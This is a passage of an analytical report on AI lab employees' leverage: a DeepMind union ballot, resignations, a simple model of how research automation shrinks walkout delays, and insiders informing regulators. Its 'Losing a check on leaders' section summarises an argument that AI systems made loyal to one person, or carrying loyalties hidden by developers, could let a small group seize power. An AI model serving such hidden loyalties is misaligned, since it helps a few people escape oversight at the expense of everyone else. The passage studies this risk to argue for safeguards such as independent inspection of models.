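Letters lapse unless someone keeps organising, and some employees have turned to unions as a more permanent option. The most advanced attempt is at Google DeepMind in London, and it grew out of anger about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology and about the Pentagon deal. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition. Fortune (2026) reports the union's figure of 98% in favour, but the voters had already joined the union, so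 the result is weak evidence of support among other staff.

Talks with the company failed. The CWU's technology officer, John Chadfield, called management's handling of them "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. On November 12 the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people, and its result would bind the company. Earlier that month Google had agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

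The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on systems that would let armies automate killing. Management says a union could negotiate only over issues like hours and holiday pay. British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, though an employer can agree to discuss more. Even if DeepMind's staff win the ballot, they could still have to rely on being hard to replace to get the right they want most.

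It would also be hard to define such a right. The Google engineers who refused military work in 2018 only had to decline work on one security feature. In 2026 the Pentagon uses the same general-purpose Gemini models as everyone else. A researcher who makes Gemini better at planning also improves it for the military, so avoiding military work might mean refusing most of her job. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan worried about the military benefiting from improvements already made.

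A union ballot would be secret, so employees would have no reason to fear their managers or please their colleagues, as they might when signing a letter. It would be a rare measure of private opinion inside a frontier AI company, although a vote for a union is not necessarily a vote against military contracts. Concern about jobs can bring out more people than concern about AI. In July, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is more than three times the number who signed *Pacing the Frontier* across all companies, though Google has far more employees than the frontier companies' research teams.

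Liguori told Steinhorn, who plainly sympathises with the union, that companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, but that no strike was close. A short strike might do less harm than she suggests, because a finished model can keep running for a while without the researchers who trained it. The strike would do more to delay the next model.

### Staying compared with leaving

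Employees who stay can threaten to leave repeatedly, an option they lose once they resign. They also hear about decisions early enough to influence them, and can argue over the wording of a contract or policy.

Current staff have to moderate their demands so that hundreds of colleagues will sign, and their leaders can reduce the pressure on themselves by signing too. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that might one day slow AI development, while Coxon could suggest a ban once he had left.

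Staying can also be riskier than it looks. Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing" according to Korbak and colleagues, signed the July letter. About two months later, OpenAI dismissed her and two other safety researchers. OpenAI denies dismissing them for speaking out, and nobody has shown that the letter played any part, but her dismissal may still make colleagues slower to sign another letter.

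Resignations and pressure from current employees worked best together. At DeepMind, Liguori's resignation brought press coverage of the gag clause, and current employees kept pressing the company to change it. At OpenAI, the dispute over the Pentagon deal involved a senior resignation, protests by remaining staff and a customer boycott. Both companies conceded terms they could change without giving up the business itself. Google refused when its staff asked it to abandon a whole line of work, and they had no way to impose consequences for the refusal.

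That would take something closer to a strike, or a credible threat by many hard-to-replace employees to quit at once. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

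## How automated AI research changes what insiders can withhold

The usual explanation of AI researchers' power is that very few people can do their work. Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, makes this case in the essay Brookings published. Airbnb could find thousands of people for most of its jobs, he argues, but an AI company needs scientists whose training takes years, so losing them could be fatal. He thinks they may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. Bahat knows the hiring market well, but venture capitalists make money when star researchers leave to found companies, so they have a reason to talk up their value.

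Scarcity gives researchers less power than this suggests, because the frontier companies hire from the same small pool, so one that loses ten people can try to recruit ten from a rival. Replacing people still takes time, because research depends on trust and on knowledge that builds up within a team, as Axios points out.

Executives also control the money and computing power. Bahat concedes this, since training a single model can cost billions of dollars. At OpenAI, researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*.

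A company can also redirect computing power when one project stalls. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company restricted work on its Astra model in August after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models received about 85% of what those models lost. Researchers who refused to work on one dangerous model might likewise do little to slow the company as a whole.

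Automation could strengthen researchers' position or weaken it. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) describes two opposing effects: AI lets a laboratory take on more work, but it also does work that researchers used to do.

### How much agents can do

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated.

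*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. OpenAI could therefore more easily do without the people who watch training runs than the engineers who write its inference code.

METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's published estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

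OpenAI's success rates cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate, and agents seem weaker at deciding what is worth doing. The Rundown AI reports that people OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". A company relying on agents would therefore still need people to choose what to try and to check the results.

### How long a walkout would delay a company

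A simple model shows what these measurements could mean for a group of researchers who resign together. It assumes the following:

- The company has 100 researchers and, at full strength, needs 12 months to finish a new model.
- Half of them resign on the first day, including half of those who do each kind of task.
- The company replaces them at a steady rate, over 4 months if hiring is fast and 12 months if it is slow. The recruits are as good as the people they replace.
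- Agents can do either 20% or 80% of the researchers' work, and the company has enough computing power to run them.

If agents can replace people, they take over their share of the leavers' work and only the rest goes undone. At 20% automation, the company starts with 80% of half its work missing, or 40%. The gap shrinks steadily to zero, so it averages 20% while hiring lasts. Over 4 months, that adds up to a delay of 0.8 months. In general, where s is the share who leave, a is the share of work that agents can do and H is the number of months hiring takes,

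delay = s × (1 − a) × H / 2

The result is different if nothing the agents produce can be used until people finish the remaining human tasks. This case also assumes that only specialists can do those tasks, and that they make up 80 of the 100 researchers at 20% automation and 20 at 80%. Half of the specialists have left, so the whole project starts at half speed regardless of how much the agents can do, and the delay is s × H / 2.

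| | Fast hiring | Slow hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can replace people, 20% automation | 0.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Agents can replace people, 80% automation | 0.2 months | 0.6 months |
| Human tasks hold up everything, 20% automation | 1 month | 3 months |
| Human tasks hold up everything, 80% automation | 1 month | 3 months |

More automation cuts the delay by three quarters if agents can replace people. If the whole project has to wait for tasks that only people can do, the delay stays the same, but far fewer people can cause it. At 80% automation, ten specialists could delay the project by three months by resigning if hiring is slow, and the other 40 resignations would not add to the delay. When there were 80 specialists, ten resignations would have delayed it by only about three weeks. The remaining specialists would keep this leverage only until agents learned to do their tasks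 too.

The model probably understates delays by ignoring that recruits are rarely as useful as their predecessors from the first day. It also ignores computing power, which leads it to overstate delays. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in discovering better methods. On that assumption, halving the labour would slow discovery by only 29%, since √0.5 is about 0.71.

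A delay also sets a company back further as research speeds up. If the company is progressing at twice its old pace, a three-month delay loses it what used to be six months of progress, while unaffected rivals pull ahead. Its leaders might therefore give in to a threat they would once have ignored.

### Are the human tasks a bottleneck?

OpenAI's September report somewhat supports the idea that the tasks humans still do slow down the rest of the research. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

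But a strict bottleneck is hard to reconcile with how much code Anthropic now produces. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck, he argues, spending all their time on it would only double it, so they could use at most twice as much code as before and an eightfold increase would make no sense.

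Kwa acknowledges that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and that researchers may produce code they hardly need. Either could make the eightfold figure misleading. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's finding.

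The evidence best fits the view that AI research still depends partly on people, but that the tasks it needs them for are changing. The people with the most leverage today are probably those who choose research ideas, check agents' results and write the most difficult code. Even ideas may not stay scarce for long. When OpenAI staff sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to humans, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent was willing, in a hypothetical trade, to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That is only a stated preference, but few managers would have considered such a trade if they thought their colleagues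 irreplaceable.

Researchers are also helping to end the scarcity that gives them bargaining power. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left in 2026 and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to improve their successors. Someone who takes such a job gets all of the pay but bears only a small part of the loss in researchers' bargaining power, so few will refuse the work to protect that power unless others agree to refuse it too.

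### Losing a check on leaders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that replacing people with AI would remove one of the oldest checks on the misuse of power. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce, and any of these people could refuse. In Manila in 1986, Marcos's armoured column stopped because its crews would not drive through a crowd. Advanced AI could replace soldiers, officials and workers, and whoever controlled it could make it loyal to a single person. AI-driven vehicles would stop for a crowd only if someone had designed them to. A small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, could then seize power with almost nobody's cooperation.

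A leader who can't tell in advance which subordinates will refuse an order has a reason to hold back, and he would lose that reason if his subordinates were predictable machines. This is true even if refusal has never been a reliable check. Soldiers have often fired on crowds, and Nixon needed only one willing official to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor.

AI systems might also refuse illegal orders. If a developer trained a model to do so, every copy would behave the same way, which no army can guarantee of its soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building systems that won't assist a coup. But the people who train a model decide what it will refuse, and they could retrain it to comply. The safeguard therefore works only if someone independent can inspect the model, including for loyalties that its developers have hidden.

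Staff leverage does not always restrain leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees used theirs to defeat a board that was trying to hold the chief executive to account. If agents had been able to do the employees' work, the directors could have ignored the staff letter, as long as Microsoft kept supplying computing power. Automation shifts power to whoever controls the agents and the machines they run on, which could be a chief executive, a board, a cloud provider or a government. The worry about losing staff as a check applies to any of them.

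AI companies still depend on many people, including their own staff, chipmakers and electricity suppliers. The argument is strongest as a warning about what happens once leaders no longer need them.

### Informing outsiders

Insiders can withhold labour effectively only while the company needs it, and usually only if many of them act together. But one person with good evidence can be enough to inform outsiders. Frances Haugen controlled nothing that Facebook needed, and her documents would have been just as informative if software could have done her job.

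Research automation shows how much outsiders rely on people with inside access. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

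METR could say this because Anthropic had given it private data and let it interview about 15 employees. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the redacted evidence. A subpoena could force the company to hand over documents, but legislators would still need someone who knew which ones to ask for and whether anything was missing.

Automation erodes this power too, though more slowly, because fewer people will see the work. Imagine that each person who knows about a serious danger has a 2% chance of telling outsiders, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one of them speaks is

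1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With 20 people, it falls to about 33%. Each of the 20 might feel more responsible because fewer colleagues could speak up instead, but to make up the difference, each would have to be nearly five times as likely to speak.

The people who remain may also know less about what other teams are doing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This saves time, but researchers lose a chance to hear about one another's problems. Even an employee with full access to a project may be unable to explain what thousands of agents did on it.

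Researchers who are hard to replace today could use that position to win protections that would still hold if they became easy to replace. For example, a law could entitle independent evaluators to interview staff and read complete logs of what AI agents did. Logs that the company could not alter might be a better record than employees' memories.
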